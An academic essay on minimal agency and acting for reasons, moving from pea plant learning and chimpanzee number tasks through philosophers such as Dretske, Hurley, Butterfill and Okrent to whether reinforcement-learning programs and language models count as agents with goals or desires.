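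Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, report newer evidence of a different kind. They exposed mimosa plants to a repeating cycle of two days with light and one without. Within about 15 days, the plants were moving more in the dark early hours before days when light was due. Vishton and Bartosh also varied the length of the days to test whether the plants were tracking time or the number of lit periods, and concluded that the number mattered. If the result holds up, experience changed these plants' behaviour, but the result does not yet show that a cue gained control of a movement because of what it indicated. An internal rhythm that had adjusted to the three-day cycle would be a simpler explanation for the first part of the result, so the experiments with altered days are the important ones.

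### What a trained pea would mean for Dretske

If someone does repeat the original result and rules out interference from the wind, the pea's behaviour would be very close to recruitment. Whatever state in the pea registers the wind would guide growth because it had indicated where light would come from.

Dretske could object that the lamp came on at the scheduled time whichever way the seedling leaned. Psychologists would call this Pavlovian learning, as opposed to instrumental learning, in which an animal's own act produces the result. But the sea slug's learning was also Pavlovian, and Lockery and Stich considered it close enough to Dretske's account, so it is hard to see why the pea should not qualify too.

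He could also accept the conclusion. His account of minimal rationality does not mention nerves, and an account of what acting for a reason *is* should not guarantee in advance that only animals can do it, even if critics might call a pea with reasons absurd. The more serious worry is that the account would then explain less about agency than people expect. A trained pea would resemble the pigeon that pecks at a light because the light comes before food. To show that the pea's growth was goal-intended, researchers would have to change how much it needed light and find that this changed how much it followed the fan, before any further training.

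So far, no finding about plants requires Dretske to choose. If the original pea result was due to chance or the wind, it isn't a problem for his account.

### Peas that reach for a support

A climbing pea sweeps its tip in slow circles as it grows, and its tendrils coil round whatever they touch. Umberto Castiello's group at the University of Padua films this movement and reconstructs it in three dimensions to measure how fast the tendrils move, and when and how far they spread apart. In 2019 the group reported that peas spread their tendrils differently for thick and thin supports before touching them. Similarly, a person reaching for a cup opens their hand to fit the cup before touching it.

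Other experiments vary the task. The plants in *Temporal dynamics of plant movement under task constraints* had a small or a large support, either 5 or 10 cm away. For *'United we stand, divided we fall'*, researchers grew two peas in a pot with nothing else to climb, so they had to twine round each other to climb towards the light. The researchers compared these pairs with peas growing alone and peas next to a wooden pole, with eight repetitions of each arrangement. They presented the twining as evidence of joint action, a term psychologists use for actions such as two people carrying a table or shaking hands.

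In 2024 the Padua group went further and described climbing plants' behaviour as driven by an intention to achieve goals. In people, a motor intention represents the result of a movement and guides the details of the movement as it happens. A person who wants a drink may form a motor intention when reaching for the glass, without thinking about it.

The cameras record the shape and timing of a movement. These show that something about the support affects the plant before contact, which is interesting because peas have no eyes, but they do not show that anything in the plant represents grasping the support. A thicker pole might cast more shade, reflect different light or affect the roots more, and any of these could alter growth on one side of a tendril. The group's own work suggests that the roots help detect a support's thickness.

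Researchers could first identify the cue by varying it separately from the support, much as the Darwins painted shoots to find out what steers a seedling. For example, they could give a thin pole the shade of a thick one. If the tendrils then opened as they do for a thick pole, this would identify the cue. It would not settle whether the movement is intended, because people also open their hands too wide when they misjudge the size of a cup. Researchers could next move the pole while the tendrils were approaching. If the tendrils corrected their course by several different routes, that would be evidence against a fixed response to the cue, though seedlings also correct their course without representing where they are going.

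The evidence does not show that a pea plant's approach to a pole depends on the result of grasping. Researchers could test this by letting a plant climb two kinds of pole, one that holds and one that collapses, then offering both kinds again and filming the approach before contact. If the plant approached the collapsing kind differently from the start, it would at least have learned something about the poles. If that difference also disappeared when the plant already had enough support, its behaviour would begin to look like wanting to grasp a pole and expecting to succeed.

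Some botanists already accept that plants have purposes. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, from 2026, describes plants as purposeful agents that combine information about the present with their own history and judge future threats. According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review from the same year, disputes like this are mostly about how to interpret the evidence. That seems right for dodder, a parasitic plant, since everyone accepts that it finds its hosts by scent and the dispute is over whether to call this cognition. The review's claim doesn't fit the peas trained with wind and light, because researchers disagree about whether those plants learned anything at all.

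## A chimpanzee choosing sweets and a person running for a bus

Unlike a pea plant, a chimpanzee clearly wants things and will try several ways of getting them. Philosophers disagree about whether it does anything for reasons of its own. Some hold that only a creature that can recognise a reason as a reason can act for one. This requirement would probably exclude chimpanzees, and it might also exclude people on the many occasions when they act without considering why.

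### Pointing to the smaller dish

Sarah Boysen, a psychologist at Ohio State University, wanted to know whether chimpanzees deceive each other, and began with a game that should have been easy. According to the review *Primate Numerical Competence*, a chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. An experimenter gave the sweets in that dish to a second chimpanzee and those in the other dish to the first, so the first chimpanzee had to point to the dish with fewer sweets to get more.

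The first chimpanzee to choose, Sheba, could already count, but she kept pointing to the dish with more. The experimenters changed the choice from one sweet or two to one or four, and then to one or six, so that she lost more sweets with each mistake, but she did not improve. After 24 sessions the two animals swapped roles, and Sheba's partner, who had been receiving the larger share all that time, did no better. Competition between them was not the cause, because five chimpanzees who each played alone for 20 sessions pointed to the smaller number in only 26 to 31 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

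The experimenters then replaced the sweets with numerals. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, report that the chimpanzee making the choice immediately picked the smaller numeral and so got the larger reward. In one run of nine sessions, Sheba chose the smaller numeral in 53 of 72 trials but the smaller number of sweets in only 6 of 36. She did equally well with new pairs of numerals, so she had not just learned to pick the numeral 1. Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found the same immediate improvement in all five animals. In earlier training, Sheba had learned at different times to choose the larger and the smaller of two numerals, so she may already have had a suitable rule, but she used it only when the dishes held numerals.

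The appeal of visible food does not fully explain the failure. When the chimpanzees chose between piles of stones and received sweets as the reward, they did not do significantly better as a group than when they chose between sweets, though two of them improved somewhat. *Size matters* (Boysen, Berntson and Mukobi, 2001) found that chimpanzees generally chose the dish with the greater total mass of sweets, and that the size of each sweet influenced them more than the number. Perhaps they are strongly inclined to choose whatever looks like more, which would usually serve them well.

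Some apes can overcome this tendency. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, and some individuals of each species solved the task without numerals. The apes did better when the food was hidden under coloured lids that they had learned to associate with different amounts. They did worse when the dish they needed to point to was empty, even though pointing to the dish with food then got them nothing.

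### Reasons that work only in some places

Hurley uses Sheba to illustrate how an animal might have reasons of its own only in some contexts, which Hurley calls islands of practical rationality. When the dishes hold numerals, Sheba has a reason to choose the smaller numeral, namely that it will get her more sweets. This reason may not be available to her when the dishes hold sweets.

On this account, a reason belongs to the animal only if two conditions hold. The first is that the animal can try different means to the same end, and that what it does depends on both what it wants and how it takes things to be. The pigeon that pecked at a light because food had always followed the light doesn't meet this condition, since it wasn't pecking in order to get food. Pointing at real sweets may be more like the pigeon's pecking than like choosing a means.

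The second condition is that the animal can make a mistake. There has to be a difference between pursuing one goal badly and pursuing another goal well. Suppose a thermostat set to 68°F keeps a room at 65°F. Its tendencies to switch on and off do not determine whether it is failing to reach 68°F or succeeding in maintaining 65°F. Hurley thinks mistakes become possible when a system controls its behaviour in more complex ways and has a history that gives its behaviour a function. Sheba's choice is a mistake because she is trying to get sweets for herself. It does not count as success at feeding her partner, since chimpanzees did not evolve to point at food in order to give it away.

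Neither condition requires full concepts, which for Hurley means being able to separate the elements of a thought and recombine them in any context. Hurley gives the hypothetical example of a monkey that has seen A dominate B, and B dominate C, and treats A as dominant over C. The monkey might be unable to make the same inference about which of three trees has the most fruit, yet it could still use what it had inferred about rank in several ways, depending on what it wanted.

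People's reasoning can also depend on context. In a well-known task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people have to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. They need to turn over the D and the 7, but 90 to 95 per cent choose only the D, or the D and the 3. They do much better when they have to look for cheats who take a benefit without meeting a requirement. We would not conclude from their mistakes with letters and numbers that they have no reason for checking the right card when they catch a cheat.

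A critic might say that without general concepts, the monkey is not following a rule and so cannot break one. Hurley replies that concepts would not solve this problem. If a person made the inference about rank but not about fruit, we could still ask whether they had misapplied a general rule or correctly applied a narrower one. Hurley admits that this is not a conclusive defence, since philosophers have no agreed account of what it is to follow a rule. But it leaves critics to explain what concepts would add.

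### Could Sheba not help herself?

Sheba may have understood the game all along and been unable to stop herself pointing to the larger pile. Young children have similar trouble. In one experiment, a child could see which of two boxes held chocolate, but the experimenter took whatever was in the box the child pointed to. Children under three kept pointing to the chocolate. In a later experiment, three-year-olds did better if they used an arrow on a dial instead of a finger, though the improvement did not appear on the first trial. The arrow may have made it easier to hold back, or helped them see what pointing would achieve.

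Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999) gave chimpanzees a choice between a dish of sweets and a numeral (*Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*). Overall, the animals did about as well as they did with two numerals. Three of the five succeeded, while one favoured the sweets and one the numerals, whatever the amounts. Hurley takes this as evidence against the self-control explanation. On that explanation, real sweets should have been even harder to resist next to a numeral, which isn't edible, than next to other sweets.

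The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only five animals. The apes that did better when lids hid the food may have found it easier to control themselves, or the lids may have worked as symbols, as the numerals did. Hurley does not need to settle this, because Sheba has a reason for choosing the smaller numeral on either explanation. The two explanations do have different implications for her behaviour with real sweets. If she lacked self-control, she had a reason to point to the smaller dish and acted against it, much as Darwin jumped back from the snake even though he knew the glass protected him.

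Experimenters have also yet to show that Sheba's successful choices depend on her wanting the sweets. They could let her eat sweets until she wanted no more and see whether she still picked the smaller numeral. They could also change the rule so that she received the number she chose, and see how soon she switched to the larger one.

### Running without considering why

A woman sees the last bus about to leave and runs for it, but misses it by a wide margin. Butterfill asks whether she ran because she thought she could reach the bus before it left, or because she thought the driver might see her running and wait. She may have had one of these thoughts, but more probably she felt only dismay at the thought of missing the bus. Her running was still purposive, and there may have been particular reasons without which she would not have run.

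In Butterfill's terms, the person running for the bus probably ran because running was in fact reasonable, not because she took it to be reasonable. An action can change from the first kind to the second partway through. For example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but not why it should console him. Once she works out why, she keeps kissing him, now partly because it makes sense to her.

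The runner wants to catch the bus and runs because of that desire, so her behaviour is goal-intended whether or not she has a view about why running is a good way to catch it. Butterfill's distinction concerns whether she has such a view.

### Why Ashwin buys lilies

In Butterfill's example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates it when anyone gives her flowers. Either fact would make the lilies a sensible purchase, but perhaps only the first is Ashwin's reason for buying them. Butterfill compares two theories of what would make the first fact his reason and not the second.

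The philosophers Butterfill calls Mentalists, including Donald Davidson and David Velleman, look for the answer in Ashwin's mind. In the simplest version of their view, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason because he acts on the belief that she likes them. If he had acted instead on the belief that she appreciates any flowers, his reason would have been different.

Teleologists, including Ruth Millikan and Rowland Stout, start from what the action is for. On their view, Ashwin's reason is whatever has to be true for his action to achieve its purpose in the normal way. Millikan explains "normal" by the past. In a simplified version of her theory, earlier gifts of lilies cheered people up because those people liked lilies, and these successes help to explain why Ashwin buys lilies now. Stout explains it by what the process behind the action is suited to, whatever its history. On his account,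 Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason if that process suits his purpose provided she likes them.

Teleologists and Mentalists could name the same reason for every action. A Teleologist can say that *because* the normal success of Ashwin's action depends on Sarah liking lilies, the belief behind it is that she likes them. A Mentalist says that *because* he acts on this belief, the normal success of his action depends on her liking lilies. They disagree about which fact explains the other, so finding out more about Ashwin's reasons need not settle the dispute.

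Butterfill therefore looks for actions that only one theory can explain. One is a rat pressing a lever to get sugar. Rats probably cannot think about their reasons, but this is a problem for Mentalists only if they require an agent to see its reasons as reasons, as Butterfill thinks they must. The other is Tom overtaking recklessly to impress Ayesha while she is in the car, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. If his reasons are the conditions under which his action normally succeeds, they will always favour what he does, so it is hard to see how he can be acting irrationally.

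A Teleologist could reply that Tom's overtaking has a purpose because showing off has often impressed people in the past, and that it fails because Ayesha dislikes showing off. This explains the failure, but it would apply equally to a driver who mistakenly thought Ayesha admired daring, and that driver would be misguided, not irrational. To explain the difference, we have to mention that Tom knows she doesn't admire it. The example therefore supports the claim that people's own view of their reasons matters, though it is less clear that this requires two kinds of action. Perhaps there is only one kind, which people can also judge.

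### Seeing a reason as a reason

Christine Korsgaard and John McDowell, among other philosophers, think rationality requires reflection. Drawing on Korsgaard, Melis and Monsó say that reflection involves both recognising a consideration as a reason and assessing it in thought. People often do both when they answer "Why?". Suppose Bill expects the unions to call off a rail strike because he has heard on the radio that the employers accepted their demands. He understands that this news bears on the strike and that the weather forecast does not. Many philosophers, including Korsgaard and McDowell, associate the ability to reflect on reasons with language.

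One of Butterfill's examples makes it natural to conclude that a fact becomes someone's reason only when that person sees it as supporting the act. Richard wants a junior colleague to think well of him, and he does her favours because he believes she is rich. But he also thinks that favours do not impress rich people. Her wealth impels him to do the favours, but it is not his reason for doing them, because he does not see it as supporting what he does.

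The requirement also explains how we criticise people. We can ask Richard to justify his favours, point out that they won't work, and expect him to reconsider. If he had failed to see that her wealth was relevant, we could criticise him for that oversight but not for acting against his own reasons. We can't ask Sheba to justify pointing to a dish, and on the demanding view a chimpanzee is not answerable for its mistakes, even when it gets fewer sweets because of them.

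But a less demanding requirement would exclude Richard's case too. We could say that a consideration is an agent's reason only if the agent's behaviour is suitably sensitive to whether the act will achieve its end. Richard's favours do not depend on whether he expects them to work, so his colleague's wealth would not count as his reason for doing them. The requirement would not exclude a rat with little training, which presses less once pressing no longer brings food.

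The woman running for the bus is also a problem for the demanding view. Its defenders can say that she need not think about her reasons while running, provided she could explain them if asked. But she may know that she was trying to catch the bus and still be unable to say whether she ran to reach it or to get the driver's attention. Defenders must then either deny that she ran for a reason or require only that she know her purpose, which takes much less reflection.

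### Why instrumental reasons come first

The philosopher Mark Okrent, in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, traces the demanding view to Kant and a less demanding one to Aristotle. For Kant, to act for a reason is to act because one acknowledges a rule. Robert Brandom adds that acknowledging a rule requires putting it into words. Both traditions, in Okrent's account, take beliefs and desires to be the states that explain actions rationally. Combined with Brandom's requirement, this implies that animals without language have no beliefs or desires of their own, and that people who say a lion wants a buffalo are speaking as if it were rational.

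Okrent thinks the lion does want the buffalo. She crouches in the long grass if she takes it to be upwind of her, but may circle round it if she takes it to be downwind. Her goal and her perception of the situation together explain what she does. The wind direction alone does not, because she may misjudge it or may not be hungry. She has a reason of her own to crouch if, given how she perceives things, crouching would help her catch the buffalo. She does not need to think about her perceptions or recognise that she has a reason.

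Not everything with a goal meets this standard. Okrent excludes plants and simple animals such as wasps because, unlike lions, they do not adapt flexibly to new conditions or correct their mistakes. These requirements are close to Hurley's two conditions.

Okrent then argues that acting for a goal comes before following a rule. Speaking a language involves using words correctly. On the Kantian account, a speaker who does this for a reason must acknowledge a rule about how to use the words, but acknowledging a rule already requires language, so a child could never begin to speak. But a toddler who says "juice" to get juice has a goal and a means to it before she can consider whether she is using the word correctly. In Okrent's view, lions can act for the instrumental reasons that Aristotle described without following rules, but nothing could follow rules for Kantian reasons unless it could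 already act for instrumental ones.

Okrent's argument about what comes first gives good grounds for rejecting the claim that *all* reasons depend on acknowledging rules in words. It does not rule out the Kantian reply that learning to reflect changes the instrumental reasons people started with. An adult who wants juice can ask whether to have any, and perhaps this makes her wanting it different in kind from the toddler's.

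### Do any animals assess their evidence?

Melis and Monsó instead accept the demanding standard for the sake of argument and suggest that animals could meet it by responding to signs that a source of evidence is unreliable. If an animal can do this without language, reflection does not require it.

In one experiment, researchers repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of one monkey's call that means another group is near, when no group was there. The listeners soon paid it little attention. They also quickly came to dismiss a different call with a similar meaning from the same monkey, but they still responded to other monkeys. In another study, dogs tended to stop following a person's directions after that person had misled them, but they followed directions from somebody new.

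In a test with lenses that made a large grape look small and a small grape look large, every chimpanzee tested managed to choose the grape that was really larger. They could have succeeded by learning to pick whichever grape looked smaller. Melis and Monsó think this unlikely, because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such rules, as Boysen's experiments suggest. Melis and Monsó propose that the chimpanzees understood that the lenses were affecting how the grapes looked.

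That may be right, but an animal could learn how big a grape is behind a particular lens without thinking about evidence. People who use a car's wing mirror soon judge distances correctly and seldom think about the mirror. The monkeys paid less attention to the unreliable caller's second call but did not ignore it from the start. Melis and Monsó acknowledge this and know of no published study designed to test their proposal directly.

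These experiments also concern what animals believe, while Korsgaard's standard applies to both beliefs and actions. A chimpanzee that distrusts how a grape looks may still be unable to question its urge to point at the larger pile. An animal could therefore meet the standard for some of its beliefs but not for its actions.

### Facts and thresholds

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Experiments could show whether Sheba lacks self-control or lacks a reason when she faces real sweets, and whether apes judge their evidence or only learn how things look through a lens. Another factual question is whether people behave differently when they see why an act is reasonable. If Butterfill is right about Tom, Tom's knowledge of Ayesha's tastes at least affects how we should explain his driving.

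The argument over the runner is mostly about words. Everyone can agree that she wanted to catch the bus, that this made her run, and that she had no settled view about why running would help. Butterfill denies that she acted "for reasons" but calls her running purposive, while Hurley would allow that a reason could be her own even if she was not conscious of it. Hurley also accepts that one could describe animals as having rudimentary concepts rather than none, and says nothing important depends on the choice.

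The word "agent" works in much the same way. If an agent is something whose behaviour depends on what it wants and how it takes things to be, then the runner and the lion are agents, and so is Sheba when she chooses numerals, if her choices depend on her wanting the sweets. If an agent must also be able to assess its reasons, the runner is an agent because she can do so at other times, but it is doubtful whether the lion and Sheba are. The lower threshold is more useful for explaining behaviour, and the higher one for deciding whom to hold responsible.

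Brandom denies that animals without language have any beliefs or desires of their own. If he were right, even the lower threshold would exclude them. Okrent's argument makes Brandom's view hard to accept, since children must be able to pursue goals before they can learn to talk.

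## Image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models

Dretske doubted that a computer could meet even the lower threshold. *Machines and the Mental* (1985) argues that people without special skills or knowledge are still rational agents, while even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential. *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) adds that symbols carry information only for something to which they matter, as the total on a shop's till matters to the shopkeeper but not to the till that correctly added up the prices.

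### What the designer builds in

Dretske attributed a thermostat's response to the engineer, and in a 1993 paper he applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in general. According to Butlin, he argued that nothing artificial can be genuinely intelligent, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and whatever is artificial does not.

Butlin finds this surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in networks of simple connected units. Engineers choose such a network's layout and training method, but the training sets the strength of each connection. So although people built the network, most of what it does can still come from learning. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) think the old complaint that algorithms yield only what people put into them is increasingly out of date. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing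 against itself. Its developers say it played better as they removed human input.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske's paper, suggests that engineers could install states that represent nothing at first but are "destined" to represent particular things later. Dretske could object that the installed connections would still be the engineers' doing. But if the machine forms the connections itself through experience, it doesn't seem to matter that somebody foresaw the result, since teachers can often foresee what their pupils will learn.

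### A classifier that pursues nothing

AlexNet, a program from 2012 that helped establish modern machine learning, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it gave each category a probability for each picture. It then received the correct label, and a standard procedure adjusted its connections to make that label more probable next time.

AlexNet does not pursue anything, but Butlin points out that it seems to meet Dretske's conditions for action. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training made that pattern produce the output "panda" because of the correlation. This looks like recruitment, so by Dretske's conditions each label AlexNet produces should be an action. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, but having a function is not enough to make something an agent, since a heart has a function and is not an agent.

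Dretske could answer that AlexNet has nothing like a desire. On his account, a desire is a readiness to learn from a result, whereas AlexNet learns from the correct label, which is the same whatever output it produces. This is a reasonable defence, but Dretske would have to concede that an output is not an action just because an indicator has gained control of it. The learning must also depend on what the output brings about, which is close to the amendment Butlin proposes.

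### Passing credit back to an early move

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input and the outputs do not affect what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes a number, called the reward, that measures how well things are going without identifying the best output. The system's outputs also change the situation it faces next.

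DQN, a program from 2015, used reinforcement learning to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and it learned each game separately. A move that scores nothing may be necessary for a high score later, so the program needed a way to credit such moves.

For each situation *s* and move *a*, DQN estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect from then on. After making the move, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the temporal difference error:

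*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best move in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if the move turned out better than the program estimated.

Suppose that a player must pick up a key, open a door and take some treasure. Only the treasure scores, and it is worth 100 points. The player can instead take a coin at the start, which is worth 20 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, and let each error change the estimate by half the error's size. The program has already learned the coin's value, but its other estimates start at zero. While exploring, it happens to go for the treasure four times, with these estimates after each game:

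| Game | Pick up the key | Open the door | Take the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 45 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 61.9 | 93.8 |

In the first game, taking the treasure produces an error of 100 + 0 − 0 = 100, so its estimate rises to 50. In the second, opening the door scores nothing but leads to a move now estimated at 50. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45, and the door's estimate rises to 22.5. In the third, the error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 22.5 − 0 = 20.25, so the key's estimate rises to about 10.1. After the fourth game, the key's estimate is higher than the coin's 20 points. The program will now choose the key because it leads to the treasure, even though picking up the key has never scored a point.

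Butlin proposes that an agent must learn to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their instrumental value, which AlexNet does not do. This means that information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the process, and that the process must serve to increase reward over a whole episode of interaction. A robot that engineers have programmed to take the best route through a maze does not meet this condition, because it has not learned the route. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally does not meet it either, because its choices never change the situation it faces.

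A rat with a single lever is in much the same position as the slot-machine program. Butlin can presumably still count the rat as an agent, because the condition applies to how the rat learns, and rats can also learn routes through mazes. But then two systems could learn the same response from the same reward, and only one would be an agent, because of what else it could have learned.

### Programs that have stopped learning

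Engineers sometimes train a program until it plays well and then switch off its learning. Butlin holds that such a program is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. A second program trained by supervised learning to copy all its moves would not be an agent, though the two would play identically. Butlin accepts that, for the same reason, Swampman would not be an agent when he first appeared.

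A frozen program can no longer learn, and the ability to learn best distinguished the trained rat from the scarlet gilia. If the game changed so that the key no longer opened the door, the program would keep collecting the key indefinitely. But the ability to learn may not be essential to acting for a reason. A man whose amnesia prevents him from forming lasting memories may still go to the kitchen because he wants coffee, and turn back when he sees that the jar is empty. His present wants and beliefs control what he does. It would be better to ask whether the frozen program also has wants and beliefs that control what it does than to ask only how it was trained.

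In DQN's case, it is not. Suppose the program now loses 100 points for taking the treasure. Its stored estimate for the key is still 25.3, so it still picks up the key. If it can learn, it will have to take the treasure and lose points before its estimates for the door and then the key can fall. Adams's overtrained rats likewise adjusted only once they received pellets again. DQN's play therefore resembles a habit, even though the program learned each move for the sake of later rewards. Butlin notes that the account is not meant to distinguish habits from what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour.

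Some programs can adjust sooner. R-Max, an older method, keeps one table of the situations it expects each move to lead to and another of the rewards in each situation. It adds up the rewards several moves ahead and picks the move that begins the best sequence. If someone changes the entry for the treasure, its next choice changes too, without any further play. In this respect it resembles a rat that has had little training. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that reinforcement learning systems are minimal agents, and that those that use a model to search ahead can do something one could reasonably call acting for reasons.

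*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the stricter view that an agent's essential property is the ability to model the outcomes of actions it might take. On this view, DQN is not an agent. This is mainly a disagreement about the word "agent", since everyone can agree about how DQN chooses its moves.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a trained program's goal, if it has one, may not be the one its designers rewarded. If the treasure was always gold in training, the program may have learned to head for anything gold. A test in which the treasure is blue and something worthless is gold would distinguish the two goals. Without such a test, it is uncertain which goal the program has, just as it is uncertain whether a jay's inner state represents monarchs or only poisonous ones.

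### Natural selection as a training method

A bird benefits from the first twig it collects only later, when there are eggs in the nest. If natural selection favoured twig-collecting because it leads to a nest, then selection also seems to be sensitive to instrumental value. Selection would then resemble the training method Monte Carlo control, in which a program plays many games to the end and averages the total reward that followed each move. Butlin considers this method sufficient for agency, even though the program never has to represent where a move leads.

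Butlin's view still excludes plants and animals that build nests by instinct, because it also requires learning. Butlin adds that a system with goals stores information about what followed its outputs and uses it to modify itself. Natural selection doesn't involve storing such information. A bird that raises many chicks passes on useless traits along with useful ones, and the useful ones become more common only over many generations. But Monte Carlo control also gives credit to useless moves made in winning games, and needs many games to correct this.

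The more important difference is that learning changes an individual, whereas natural selection changes a population. This was already Dretske's best answer to Dennett. Butlin's amendment explains why DQN is a better candidate for agency than AlexNet, but it adds little to the argument that the flower is not an agent.

### Predicting words and earning rewards

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning, because the feedback is the word that actually came next and the model's prediction does not affect the text it receives afterwards. When the trained model writes, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but this training gave it no opportunity to learn to choose words for their effect on what follows.

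Developers then use reinforcement learning. InstructGPT, an early example, received rewards for responses that people judged to be good. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin counts chatbots trained in this way as agents in a 2024 paper, with the qualification that the training covered single responses and not whole conversations. Developers now also train models on long tasks such as programming, where a model may run code, read the error message and try again before receiving any reward. This is much closer to DQN's situation, so these models satisfy Butlin's condition more clearly.

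Software around the model can add something similar. A 2023 experiment simulated a town called Smallville with 25 characters. The software stored each character's memories and goals, and repeatedly prompted a language model to choose the character's next action. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions. Butlin counts such systems as agents because they can use their memories, and the conclusions they draw from those memories, to learn which actions serve their goals.

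Other philosophers apply different standards. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents. Their conclusion fits Barandiaran's earlier conditions, which connect agency with keeping oneself in existence. DQN would fail those conditions too. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that a model selects its outputs by likelihood, consistency or an external score. It may produce several explanations and select the most frequent one, but it does not recognise any of them as supported by reasons.

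This is the demanding standard that the woman running for the bus might also fail. The argument describes only the last step in producing an answer. A model may pick a word because it is likely, but the word may be likely because of a plan the model represents, and the argument would have to rule out this possibility.

*Against Coercion* (2026) uses a weaker standard, on which an agent is responsive to reasons if, in at least one situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would do so. The paper says that language models arguably meet this standard already. Its argument is that a model has to track its users' reasons to be useful, so there is no obvious barrier to its responding to its own. But tracking others' reasons does not show that a model can respond to its own, since a chess commentator can follow both players' reasons without trying to win.

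Another possibility is that the model is only playing a character, as an actor can play a jewel thief without wanting jewels. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, report that this view is increasingly influential, but that researchers apply several versions of it inconsistently and it is unclear what each predicts. Even a convincing case for role-play would not show that nothing in the system has a goal, because an actor still wants to play the part well.

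### What language models represent

The evidence that language models represent ends is stronger than the evidence that they want them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a model that had to reach a goal on a grid with obstacles. From the model's internal activity, the researchers decoded a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map and these plans.

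Information that researchers can decode from a model may have no influence on what the model does. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that some failures in similar grids seem to come from how models turn information into action, not from a lack of information. When the researchers transplanted written reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed that reasoning. Editing the model's internal activity gave them much less control over its action. The changes in belief that they measured did not consistently explain changes in which action the model preferred.

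Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside a model are too fragile to rely on, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. The grid study concludes that behaviour alone isn't enough. Both points seem right, since the overtrained rat showed that a system can have information about a result without using it.

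### Whether language models want anything

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that systems like the Smallville characters plausibly have beliefs and desires, because most leading theories of mind imply that they do. On one such theory, a belief or desire is a sentence-like inner state that causes behaviour in the right way, and a Smallville character has English sentences in its memory that play this role.

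They also propose a limit that makes Dretske's worry about designers more precise. Something has no mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain *everything* it does. This rules out a marionette, because the puppeteer intends each of its movements, but not the Smallville characters, since no designer had each of their actions in mind.

According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin agrees that these characters represent their goals but denies that this is enough for desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn describes a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The state works with his beliefs to produce action, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios.

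Butlin therefore adds two conditions. First, the process that selects actions must have the function of finding actions that serve the goal. It is an open question whether a model trained to predict text has acquired this function. Second, the system must form and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads someone to give up one of two conflicting aims. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of AI agents' final goals, though the agents form their own subgoals.

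In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. Given a choice of two tasks, the models tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate session. Their ratings also correlated with the quality of their work, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. Telling the models that a task was meaningless made their work worse, while encouragement, such as the promise of a reward, had mixed effects. Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation.

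These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare different tasks. A model might give counting to a billion a low rating because it will do the task badly, and the rating would then predict its performance rather than indicate what it wants.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, avoided this problem by keeping the task the same. Seven models first made many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different animals. The researchers used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. The choices also passed tests of transitivity. Goldstein (2024) argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a language model's preferences are bound to be intransitive. The test results fit poorly with that argument, although a limited set of choices can't rule out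 every inconsistency.

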